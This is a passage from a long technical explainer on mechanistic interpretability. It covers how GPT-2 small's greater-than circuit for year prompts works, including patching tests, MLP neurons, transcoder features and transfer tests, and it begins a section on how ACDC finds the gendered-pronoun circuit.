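The logit lens skips the normalisation that the model applies to the final sum. Because normalisation depends on the whole sum, the scores for one component could have a misleading scale. Hanna and colleagues checked this by patching direct routes and recording how each year's logit changed, which includes the effect of normalisation. For the most important neurons of MLP 10, the two methods gave essentially the same patterns, differing only in magnitude. They report that patching can also reproduce the results for whole heads and MLPs.

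### Is the circuit enough, and does the model need it?

The search tested one component at a time, so Hanna and colleagues still had to show that the components they had found could do the task together. In their sufficiency test, they ran the circuit's heads on the normal prompt and let their outputs reach MLPs 8 to 11 and the logits. The four MLPs could also pass their results to one another and to the logits. Everything else that reached the MLPs or the logits came from the 01 prompt. Each of the four MLPs therefore received the real start year from the circuit and misleading information from the rest of the model.

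The probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model, so the circuit kept about 89% of the original score. This is strong evidence that the circuit suffices for most of the behaviour, since much of the rest of the model was processing input with the wrong year. The drop of nine percentage points suggests that components outside the circuit help a little or, when corrupted, interfere with it.

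However, the circuit did not reproduce GPT-2 small's predictions exactly. Its cutoff sharpness was 8%, compared with 6% for the intact model. This sharper step at the start year is a mismatch, even though it might look like better performance. Some components outside the circuit may normally soften the step, or the corrupted input may have sharpened it.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports a score of 76.8% with all 12 MLPs in place and only the eight listed heads retained. This suggests that a small fraction of the model's 144 heads is enough to carry the start year forward, and that some of the performance missing from the original test may depend on other MLPs. The set-up is different, however, so the score can't be treated as an exact correction to the original 72.7%.

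To test whether the circuit was necessary, Hanna and colleagues reversed the arrangement, running the components in the circuit on the 01 prompt and those outside it on the normal prompt. The score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. The components outside the circuit could not correct the answer using the real start year.

The score fell below zero because the corrupted circuit was still active. It received 01 and presumably favoured the first years of the century, which are wrong answers to most prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that the probability difference is also negative when all of GPT-2 small runs on corrupted input. Corrupting the circuit alone therefore has the same kind of effect as hiding the real start year from the whole model.

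This test shows that GPT-2 small needs correct information in the circuit to do the task as it normally does. It doesn't show that the rest of the model couldn't do the task without the circuit. A weak backup mechanism might favour later years but be outweighed by the corrupted circuit, which favours earlier ones. To look for such a backup, researchers would have to replace the circuit's output with a neutral one, and it isn't obvious what would be neutral here. The test also doesn't show that every component of the circuit is necessary, because it corrupts them all together.

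Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size and location. Circuits with none of the original heads or none of the original MLPs performed very badly because they had no complete route from the start year to the logits. Once a circuit had at least one complete route, its performance improved with each additional component it shared with the original, and MLPs made the biggest difference. The high score in the sufficiency test therefore doesn't come just from letting a similar number of components receive the real year.

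All of these figures depend on how the researchers replaced the rest of the model. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines three published circuits, including the one for IOI, and finds that such scores change greatly with details of the method. Its argument that researchers partly choose the circuit's task when they choose a replacement also applies to GT. With the 01 prompt as the replacement, the circuit only has to supply the particular start year and turn it into a preference for later years.

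### From the start-year token to the heads

The first sufficiency test didn't show how the model gets from the token "41" to whatever information the circuit's heads use. Hanna and colleagues gave those heads normal input, which every earlier component could have helped to produce. The score of 72.7% therefore shows only that the circuit can do the rest of the task from that point.

To trace this, we need to look at the three things a head computes from the residual stream. At the last position it computes a query, q, and at each position j it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. In GPT-2 small each is a list of 64 numbers. The head's weight on position j is

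wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / 8) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / 8),

and it adds up the values in proportion to these weights, Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, before another matrix converts the result into something it can add to the residual stream. Queries and keys thus determine where the information comes from, while values determine what the head brings over.

Heads attend more strongly to some start years than to others, so the attention as well as the values can differ between 1741 and 1701. When Hanna and colleagues corrupted the queries and keys, performance fell by 15% relative to the circuit they had already tested. Corrupting the values disrupted performance entirely. The most important information is therefore in the values at the start year's position.

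Searching back from these values, the researchers found mainly MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer, L0H1, L0H3 and L0H5. Each later MLP in this group relies on the earlier ones, except that MLP 2 doesn't rely on MLP 1. Some of the MLPs also use L0H1, and MLP 0 depends mainly on the token's embedding. So the model processes the start year in several steps at its original position before the later heads move it. The patching results don't show what those steps do.

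Hanna and colleagues repeated the sufficiency test with the extended circuit. The keys and values of the later heads now received normal input only through the early components the search had found. The score was 71.5%, barely below the shorter circuit's 72.7%, so these early components supply nearly everything the heads need through their keys and values. Cutoff sharpness rose again, to 10.5%, even further from the intact model's value.

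The test was less strict for the queries, which still received normal input from the whole model. According to Conmy and colleagues, the connections feeding the queries make up more than half of the circuit's edges if all of them are counted. In their own version of the circuit, they compromised by connecting only the earlier MLPs to the queries. The auto_circuit library does the same because, according to a comment in its code for the greater-than circuit, giving the queries fully normal input would require too many edges.

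The rebuilt circuit had 262 of the 32,923 edges in a graph of GPT-2 small that treats queries, keys and values separately. On 100 prompts it scored 72% and the full model scored 84%, so it kept about 86% of the full score, close to the 88% that Hanna and colleagues' extended circuit kept. This makes it unlikely that the original result depended heavily on leaving the queries alone. The rebuilt circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.078, compared with 0.44 for the IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues rebuilt, but the comparison is rough because the two tasks have such different answers.

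Later studies have found parts of the same route with other methods. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, traced a single prompt about a war that began in 1711. The influential connections ran from the start year to the last position, and most of the active features were in the later layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLPs that divide their work among many features, only a few of them active at once. The MLP 10 features that varied most between prompts received input through L9H1 from MLP 0 features associated with two-digit numbers. This agrees with the early and late parts of the circuit found by hand and adds a direct route from L9H1 to MLP 10. The original search had emphasised the head's connection to MLP 9.

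## What the MLPs do with the start year

After the attention heads bring the start year to the last position, MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the scores of later years. Hanna and colleagues looked for an explanation in these MLPs' neurons and in how the MLPs' input represents numbers, but did not find a conclusive one. Researchers who later divided up the MLPs' work in another way described it rather differently.

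### Why one neuron can't compare years

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. Neuron i reads the residual stream x at its own position and computes one number, its activation aᵢ(x). This number multiplies wᵢ, a list of 768 numbers that stays the same for every prompt. The MLP's output is the sum of these products plus a constant list b:

MLP(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ.

According to the logit lens, neuron i therefore adds

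aᵢ(x) × (wᵢ · u(y))

to the score of year y. Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The neuron has one fixed pattern of scores over the hundred possible years, and all the start year can do is scale that pattern up or down, or flip it if the activation is negative.

The greater-than task requires a pattern of scores that changes with the start year. When the start year is 1741, "42" should score well above "41". When it is 1742, "42" is also wrong, so the step up should come between "42" and "43". But a neuron whose pattern steps up at "42" does so for every start year that activates it.

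Several neurons together can move the step. Here are three invented neurons, with their fixed patterns over four candidate end years and their activations for three start years.

| Neuron | Score for 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | Activation when the start year is 30 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

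To get the total for a candidate year, we multiply each neuron's score by its activation and add the results. With a start year of 30, the total for "40" is 2 × (−1) + 2 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2.

| Start year | Total for 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −8 | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| 50 | −7 | −1 | +1 | +6 |
| 70 | −6 | −4 | −2 | +6 |

The totals are positive for exactly the years after the start year. Yet neuron A always puts the cutoff between 40 and 60, neuron B contributes more to 40 than to 80, and neuron C never raises any year. The cutoff moves because B becomes less active and C more active as the start year increases.

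### The neurons of MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues studied MLP 10 most closely. They patched the direct connection from each of its 3,072 neurons to the logits, one at a time, using the neuron's activation from the 01 prompt. Most of these patches barely changed the probability difference, so a small share of the neurons accounts for most of MLP 10's direct contribution. This test can miss a neuron that favours later years on every prompt, because patching changes nothing if the neuron's activation is the same for 01 as for the real start year.

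The neurons that mattered have different patterns. The fourth most important raises later years whatever the start year, much like neuron A above. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others. The tenth lowers all end years when the start year falls in roughly the last ten years of the century. To the extent that it lowers them equally, it can't help the model choose among years and only shifts probability to other tokens.

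None of these neurons computes greater-than alone, but the sum of the top ten gives a rough version of it. With the top 100 or 200, the pattern is sharper, and the score rises consistently from the start year to the year after. Hanna and colleagues also patched the top ten together and got the same result as adding up their separate effects. They report that neurons in the other MLPs combine this way too.

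*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives a shorter description of the same MLP. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has one activation and one fixed output pattern, so no single feature can compute greater-than either. The researchers ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied over 100 start years, kept the top k, and set the rest to zero.

With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's original performance, and matching that took many more neurons. The results suggest that MLP 10 works approximately through a few features that are active for start years in certain ranges and raise the scores of the years that follow. Adding the 24th feature, which raises the scores of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance, and even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP. The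 comparison may also be unfair to neurons, because ranking them by how much their activations vary may not pick out the most useful ones. A neuron's activation can vary a lot with little effect on the scores of years.

### Start years in numerical order

The activations of neurons like B and C can rise or fall with the start year only if the MLP's input represents the years in a suitable way. Hanna and colleagues examined this input with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Each input is a list of 768 numbers, and using the first two directions as axes reduces it to a point on a two-dimensional plot.

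They used 97 prompts, one for each start year from 02 to 98, and mapped the residual stream at the last position as it enters MLP 8. The points lay clockwise in order of start year. The inputs of the other MLPs in the circuit were similarly ordered, and so were the outputs of L7H10, one of the heads that carry the start year. The outputs of L7H8, which is not in the circuit, were not ordered by start year.

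Much of this order is already in the token embeddings, which place 41 between 40 and 42, although the embeddings for 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads therefore only have to bring that cluster together with the other years and move the information to the last position.

Two interventions gave little support to the idea that GPT-2 small relies on this arrangement, although it looks well suited to comparing years. In one, Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions they had found with PCA, and performance barely changed. In the other, they used a method called LEACE to erase whatever a linear predictor could recover about the start year from the heads' outputs, and the probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%.

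Hanna and colleagues seem to understate this drop when they call the score only slightly lower. The loss of 17 percentage points is nearly twice the loss in their first test of the whole circuit, so the erased information probably helps. But the score is far above the −36.6% they measured when the circuit received the wrong year. Most of the useful information about the start year must have survived the erasure or reached the MLPs by another route.

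These results count against a simple account in which the MLPs depend only on the start year's position on the two-dimensional map, but the MLPs may still use numerical order. PCA selects the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones later components use, and the remaining dimensions may still identify the year.

How much the LEACE result rules out depends on how one codes the start year. If the year is a single number, LEACE removes only its linear trend. For example, if the years lay along a semicircle from left to right, erasing the left-right trend would leave the height of each point, which still distinguishes 50 from 10 and 90. If each year is a separate category, LEACE makes the average output the same for every year, which would leave much less for the MLPs to use. A score of 64.7% would then be stronger evidence that the MLPs get the year from somewhere else.

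### Number helices in larger models

Researchers have had more success linking number geometry to behaviour in larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, roughly 50 to 65 times as many as GPT-2 small has. They found that the models represent a number a approximately as a weighted combination of

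a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term puts the numbers on a line, and each cosine and sine pair puts them on a circle, where positions repeat every T numbers. With T = 10, for example, all numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle. A line combined with one circle makes an ordinary helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

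They then tested whether the models use the helix. They gave GPT-J (6 billion parameters) an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's representation with a helix fitted to the right number. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's actual representation and 6.13 for a PCA approximation with the same number of dimensions. Removing the helix dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the number's entire representation.

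The clockwise order of start years in GPT-2 small may reflect something like the T = 100 circle. If the model also has the smaller circles, removing the two map dimensions would leave them in place, which might help explain the weak effect. This is speculative because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested arithmetic problems, not comparisons, and the helix did worse than PCA on three of five further tasks, including integer division. Fitting the full helix to the start years in GPT-2 small and removing all nine of its dimensions would test this directly.

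### Goodfire's features for 1711

Goodfire published its re-examination of the task on 11 June 2025, following a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic had introduced in *Circuit Tracing* a few months earlier. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of one layer, whereas a feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one layer's MLP and helps imitate the output of that MLP and all later ones, so one feature can represent work that several MLPs do in sequence.

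Goodfire trained its transcoder on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text. The transcoder had 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total, with an average of 79 active at once. Its token accuracy was 59%, which presumably means that the model's top prediction stayed the same 59% of the time when the transcoder replaced the MLPs. For the greater-than analysis, the researchers corrected for the transcoder's errors so that the MLPs' outputs matched the originals.

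They chose features using only the prompt about the war that began in 1711. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features that contributed most to its logit. They then ran about a hundred prompts with different start years and made a heatmap for each feature showing which end years it raises or lowers. The table describes five of the features they picked out.

| Feature | When it is active | End years it raises | End years it lowers |
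|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | For start years across the century | Above 12, especially above 60 | Below about 12 |
| Narrow range | Only for start years 06 to 14 | From just above 10 to about 30 | Larger years |
| Single year | Only for start year 11 | Around 11 | None reported |
| Parity | For odd start years | Even years | Odd years |
| Smaller years | Only for start years below 27 | Years in the same low range | Larger years |

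The first feature contributed more than any other to the logit of "18". It raises later years roughly as expected for 1711, but it also raises "62" when the war began in 1790. This lack of dependence on the start year, which Goodfire found puzzling, follows from the same limit that applies to neurons. A cross-layer feature has a separate output list for each later layer, but one activation multiplies all of them, so their sum is still a fixed pattern. If the feature is active for 1790, it must raise "62" there too.

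The parity feature ranked sixth among the 146 features that contributed to the logit of "20". It is also active in ordinary text just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case. The task doesn't require an even end year after an odd start year, so this feature seems to affect the prediction without helping the comparison. The feature that favours smaller years is even less helpful, though it ranked 14th of 137 for one prediction. Other features favour multiples of five, or years ending in 2 after some start years ending in 1.

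### Comparing the features with the neurons

Goodfire describes its features as a less clean set than the neurons Hanna and colleagues found. This contrast arises partly because Goodfire presents the three most important neurons as clearly suppressing earlier years and promoting later ones, whereas Hanna and colleagues concluded that no individual neuron does this. In both studies, then, the model has to sum the effects of imperfect neurons or features to compare years correctly.

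The features also differ from the neurons. Some features are active for only a few start years, which makes them look more like entries in a table, and the parity feature has no obvious counterpart among the neurons. The features may also belong to earlier layers. Goodfire places the large-number feature in layer 8, and if the features' serial numbers follow layer order, all nine features it describes come from layers 7 to 9. None would then come from MLP 10, which had the largest direct effect in the original study. Both findings could still be true, because a cross-layer feature that starts in layer 8 can account for part of MLP 10's output.

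Using a single prompt limits what the study can show about the task as a whole. With a start year of 11, most of the hundred possible years are valid, so a feature that always favours large numbers is more useful than it would be with a start year of 90. The prompt also selects narrow features that happen to cover 11. Goodfire expects other prompts to turn up similar features for other ranges, and suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The researchers also chose to present features with clear or interesting patterns, so the examples don't show how common each kind is.

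The heatmaps also don't always match the passages of ordinary text in which a feature is most active. In those passages, the large-number feature is active around the later years in a series of dates, which suggests that it responds to earlier dates, but its heatmap hardly depends on the start year. The single-year feature's heatmap links it to 11, but in ordinary text it is active before many numbers under 30. Goodfire speculates that heatmaps mislead because they show each feature in isolation, and warns that the technique may not work for cross-layer transcoders.

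In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including Hanna and several of the Goodfire researchers, attribute the narrow features largely to how transcoders are trained. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features at once, and many specialised features can achieve this better than a few that are always active. They report a similar problem with addition, where transcoders produced features resembling a lookup table and missed the helix. The narrow features are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 small itself stores a separate rule for each small range of start years.

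More recent work suggests that the original neurons are a better unit of analysis than many researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for newer models and found that many features closely match individual neurons. In late layers, these features often account for more than half of all feature activity.

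Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders from separate training runs. Among transcoders with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 features had a close match in another run, and about 7,600 of these also matched a neuron. The rest mostly depended on the run. The models in this study have a different type of MLP from GPT-2's, so the figures may not apply to GPT-2 small. But Goodfire used only one transcoder for its greater-than analysis, and training a second would show whether the parity and single-year features appear again.

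## Whether the greater-than circuit does arithmetic

The MLPs' neurons and features show which end years GPT-2 small makes more likely for each start year, but not whether the model can compare numbers in general. A model that does arithmetic should handle prices as well as years, and find smaller numbers as well as larger ones. Hanna and colleagues therefore ran GPT-2 small, and then the year circuit alone, on several other kinds of prompt.

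In the table, YY is the number that limits the answer. The last column gives the share of the model's score that the year circuit kept in the sufficiency test.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small predicts | Share recovered by the year circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The NOUN started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Later years | 98.8% |
| The price of that ITEM ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | Higher prices | 88.9% |
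| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Larger numbers | 67.8% |
| The NOUN ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Later years, which are wrong | Over 90% |
| The NOUN lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Larger numbers | Over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | YY again | Model uses other components |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Numbers on both sides of YY | Model uses other components |
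| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | Often 04 instead of 05 | Model uses other components |

### Where the circuit transfers

The circuit recovers 98.8% on the "started … ended" prompts, which is unsurprising because they change only the words around the two years. But this is about ten points higher than the 89% or so it recovered on the prompts Hanna and colleagues used to find it. A gap of that size between two kinds of prompt therefore doesn't show that the model uses a different mechanism.

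The price prompts are a stronger test because they contain no years. Hanna and colleagues filled them with 20 items, including "necklace", "painting" and "fridge". The circuit did about as well as on its original task, so it isn't specific to dates. (*Beyond Patching* later included the price prompt as a separate task, to test how well circuits transfer.)

On the rising sequence, the year circuit alone recovered much less, 67.8%. Path patching showed that MLP 8 also relied on MLP 7, which relied on two more heads, L7H11 and L6H1. Adding MLP 7 and the two heads raised the recovery to 90.3%. These components may help the model distinguish the last number from the four before it, though Hanna and colleagues don't report what they do.

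### Where it fails

The prompt "17YY is smaller than 17" has the same correct answers as the year prompts, so the greater-than circuit could have solved it. Instead, GPT-2 small always repeated YY, using different heads and MLPs. It also failed to continue a falling sequence downwards. Given a sequence that rose in equal steps larger than one, it often added only one to the last number.

In the "ended … started" prompts, GPT-2 small activates the circuit when it shouldn't. A war that ended in 1741 can't have started in 1760, but the model favours such years, and patching parts of the circuit improves its answers. The BC prompts are weaker evidence of a mistake because they stop before the end year is complete. A war that began in 750 BC could still end in AD 760, though this is unlikely.

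Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit is also involved in the model's tendency to continue short random lists with larger numbers. The circuit is therefore active in some contexts that require a larger number, some that require a smaller one and some that require neither. Its activity on price prompts may reflect a general tendency with pairs of numbers more than any learned rule that price ranges go upwards.

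### A comparison procedure or a table of later years

These results have two possible explanations. GPT-2 small may have a general comparison procedure, in which the heads supply a number and the MLPs use its size to make every larger number more likely. Or the MLPs may work like a table memorised in training, in which the entry for "41" makes 42 through 99 more likely and the heads only select the entry. The table would be small, since there are fewer than a hundred start years.

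A lookup table would explain the circuit's success on prices as well as an arithmetic procedure would. Hanna and colleagues deliberately kept the format and the possible answers the same, so the price prompts use the same two-digit tokens as the year prompts. A table entry for "41" would work equally well in 1741 and $1741. Spelled-out numbers would be a harder test, if GPT-2 small could do the task with them.

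The wrong answers to "ended … started" also fit both explanations. The model raises the probability of numbers that are indeed greater than YY, but the prompt calls for smaller ones. A procedure that only works in one direction would make this mistake, and so would a table that only lists later years. The mistake is evidence that the model doesn't fully understand "greater than", since anyone who knows that 60 is greater than 41 also knows that 41 is less than 60.

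There is only weak evidence that the geometry of the model's number representations affects its output. This somewhat favours a lookup table over arithmetic, because a procedure that compares sizes should depend on the order of the start years. The features that respond only to narrow ranges of start years also look like table entries, though neither finding is conclusive.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and generalisation. Even if the circuit only retrieves memorised facts, GPT-2 small has to detect a suitable context, find the relevant number and activate a dedicated mechanism, which is more than recalling a fixed string. This fairly describes how the model selects the circuit. It is still unclear how the MLPs then arrive at the later years, because every successful transfer test used numbers that a lookup table of memorised answers could cover.

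To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a small model on text in which a hundred invented symbols replace the two-digit numbers. The text would include spans between some pairs of symbols but not others. A model that had placed all the symbols on a common scale could still order the missing pairs, while a table would have no entries for them. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used a similar design for a task with names. When task sentences made up 5% of the training sequences, the model reached 100% accuracy on names from those sentences and 90.3% on names that had never appeared in them.

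That experiment would show what this kind of model can learn, but not what GPT-2 small did learn. To test the existing model, researchers could average the MLPs' inputs for 1730 and 1750. If the MLPs use a scale, the cutoff should move to about 1740. If they use separate entries, the output should show two weaker steps, at 1730 and 1750. But the averaged input might be unlike anything the model normally produces, so an unclear output would be hard to interpret.

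### Year prompts in other small models

Other models can do the task without the components that Hanna and colleagues found. DistilGPT-2 was trained to imitate the outputs of GPT-2 small and has half as many layers. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that it keeps 87.7% of the greater-than circuit's performance even though it has no layers 9 to 11. The paper describes L9H1 as a comparison head, whereas Hanna and colleagues found that it carries the start year. Either way, layers 9 to 11 contain important parts of the original circuit. But the paper's score counts only the probability of later years, so the score could stay high even if the cutoff became less sharp.

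*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks performance on the greater-than task during the training of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All but the smallest ended with about the same score. The ability appeared just after the models developed induction heads, at around 2 billion tokens of training. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. In a prompt with "1732" and a final "17", it makes "32" more likely, much as the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit do. Successor heads, which make the next item in a sequence more likely, such as 33 after 32, developed at around the same time.

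Repeating the start year is a wrong answer, so another step has to follow the copying. Dahiya and Blondin's results suggest that models learn to copy first. They tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters after 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and again at the end of training. Each time, they replaced the early-layer activations at the start year's position with those from a prompt with a different year.

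| Pythia model | Change in probability difference at step 1,000 | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | +0.082 | −0.737 |
| 410 million | +0.097 | −0.667 |
| 1 billion | +0.319 | −0.733 |

The wrong year greatly hurts performance at the end of training, as expected, but helps slightly early on. Copying would explain the early improvement, because a model that repeats the start year is always wrong, but if it receives a different year and repeats that one, it will be right about half the time. Dahiya and Blondin found heads that copy names behind a similar early failure on IOI, but they didn't look for copying heads on GT.

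Researchers could also use the saved Pythia checkpoints to test the table explanation with little compute. A model that memorises the later years separately for each start year should learn common start years well before rare ones, whereas a model that learns a procedure should improve on most start years at about the same time.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each use about 1 billion parameters per token. All three gave a valid end year in 99.6% of 500 prompts. In each model, Xu chose the five heads that attended most selectively from the last position to the start year, and replaced their outputs with average ones. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia, 4.6 in OLMoE and 0.6 in OLMo. In OLMoE, disabling eight heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy slightly more, by 6.0 points.

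Accuracy understates the effect in OLMo, where the average lead of valid over invalid years fell by 1.98 logits from about 5. OLMo's five heads contribute, but other components can still produce a valid answer without them. The three models differ in how the start year reaches the end of the prompt. Xu didn't test the MLPs, so the models could still compare years in the same way once the start year gets there.

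### Comparing two given numbers

Larger models often need different prompts because of their tokenizers. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports an accuracy of 0.0% for Llama-3-8B on the greater-than task. Llama-3 splits a year into three digits and one digit, so "17" followed by another two-digit token presumably never appeared in its training data, and the model produces spaces instead. The score therefore doesn't show whether Llama-3 can compare numbers.

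Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, instead asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". This is a more direct test of comparison than GT, which gives the model only one number and leaves it to choose the other. They describe the computation as follows:

1. The model represents the size of the first number along one direction in its activations.
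2. A single attention head in layer 14 copies this information to the second number's position, where it adds to the information already there.
3. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and some of them compare the numbers within those ranges.
4. Six neurons in layer 15 combine the results into a signal for which number is larger, whatever the range.

The combined information after step 2 is

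x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction. Moving the activations around in this plane changed the model's answer predictably.

One of their patching results would be hard to explain with a lookup table of larger numbers. When they moved activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered "3", not "60". The activations carried the information that the first number was larger, but not the number itself. That model's procedure still depends on neurons that each cover a limited range, so narrow-range features in GPT-2 small wouldn't rule out a general comparison there either.

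Hindupur and colleagues sometimes had to train a direction to change the model's answer, because the main directions of variation had little effect. Hanna and colleagues only removed main directions of variation or erased linear information about the year, so training directions in GPT-2 small might find geometry that the model uses. Training can also find shortcuts that the model doesn't normally rely on. The Qwen study was also limited to pairs of numbers that were at least 10 apart and began with different digits.

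A model can also represent numbers in order without using that order to compare them. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that changing a direction for size affected comparisons when the change was made in an early layer, but not in late layers, where the numbers were still in order. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), interventions on numerical properties likewise changed answers only when made in about the first half of the layers.

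Close comparisons can help test whether a model relies on approximate size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used probes to estimate numbers from the activations of several models. The estimates were unreliable for comparing numbers that differed by less than a factor of two. Probes trained to detect the larger number directly usually did better but also had trouble with close pairs.

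*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models answer questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were nearly equal. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in one Qwen3 model's preferences. Two cues, which length had the larger numeral and which had the larger unit, explained 76%. The model seems to weigh these cues against each other instead of converting both lengths to the same unit.

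GPT-2 small's predictions on GT change abruptly from the start year to the next. If the model relied on a rough estimate of size, it should have most trouble telling neighbouring years apart. The abrupt change is easier to explain if each two-digit token has its own entry in a table, although a sufficiently precise scale could produce it too.

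## How a name leads to "he" or "she"

Hanna and colleagues found the greater-than circuit by hand, deciding after each round of patching which routes to test next. Mathwin and Corlouer had only a weekend for the gendered-pronoun task, so they used a program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), for most of the search. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC, later ran it on the same task and described the resulting route from name to pronoun in an appendix to their paper.

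### How ACDC searches

ACDC starts with the complete graph of the model and tries to remove every edge in turn. When it removes an edge, the receiving component gets the value that the sending component produced on the corrupted prompt. The search runs as follows:

1. Start at the output and list the edges that enter it, from the latest layers to the earliest.
2. Remove one of these edges and run what is left of the graph.
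3. Measure how far the resulting predictions are from the full model's, averaged over the prompts.
4. If this distance has grown by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. After testing all the edges into one component, move back to the next component and repeat.

Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so its incoming edges go too.

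The distance in step 3 is the KL divergence (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler). If P(t) is the full model's probability for the next token t, and Q(t) is the probability from the reduced graph, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Here is an invented example for the prompt about Dave, which treats all tokens other than "he" and "she" as one.

| Next token | Full model | Without edge A | Without edge B |
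|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| she | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| anything else | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.088 | 0.005 |

If these were the first edges tested, a threshold of 0.05 would keep A and remove B. A threshold of 0.1 would remove A as well, and one of 0.001 would keep B as well. The threshold therefore sets the size of the circuit, and the method doesn't determine the right value. Conmy and colleagues show its effect on a small four-layer model that fills in a variable name in the documentation of a Python function. A threshold of 0.005 left 258 of the 1,377 edges and a KL divergence of 0.33, while a threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges and a KL divergence of 1.2. The KL divergence can end up far above the threshold because each test compares the graph only with its state just before that removal, so many small increases add up.

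ACDC can also miss part of a circuit when two components supply the same information. It removes the first one it tests because the second still supplies that information, and then it has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model where either of two heads was enough to produce the output. An edge missing from an ACDC circuit may therefore still carry information that the intact model uses.

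### The route through "is"

For GP, Conmy and colleagues gave the graph separate nodes for different positions in the sentence. The name, "is", the noun ("friend" or "person"), "isn" and "'t" each had their own, and the remaining words shared a group. This makes the search slower, but it can show where in the sentence a component does its work. At a threshold of 0.05, the main route for "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" was:

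1. At "Dave", L0H4 and MLP 0 process the name's embedding, and MLPs 3 and 5 work on the result.
2. At "is", L4H3 and L6H0 attend to "Dave" and bring over information about the name.
3. MLP 7 processes that information, still at "is".
4. At "'t", L9H7 and L10H9 attend to "is" and write information that favours the expected pronoun.

MLPs 10 and 11 had the largest direct effects on the output. Both can use the outputs of L9H7 and L10H9, because attention heads run before the MLP in the same layer.

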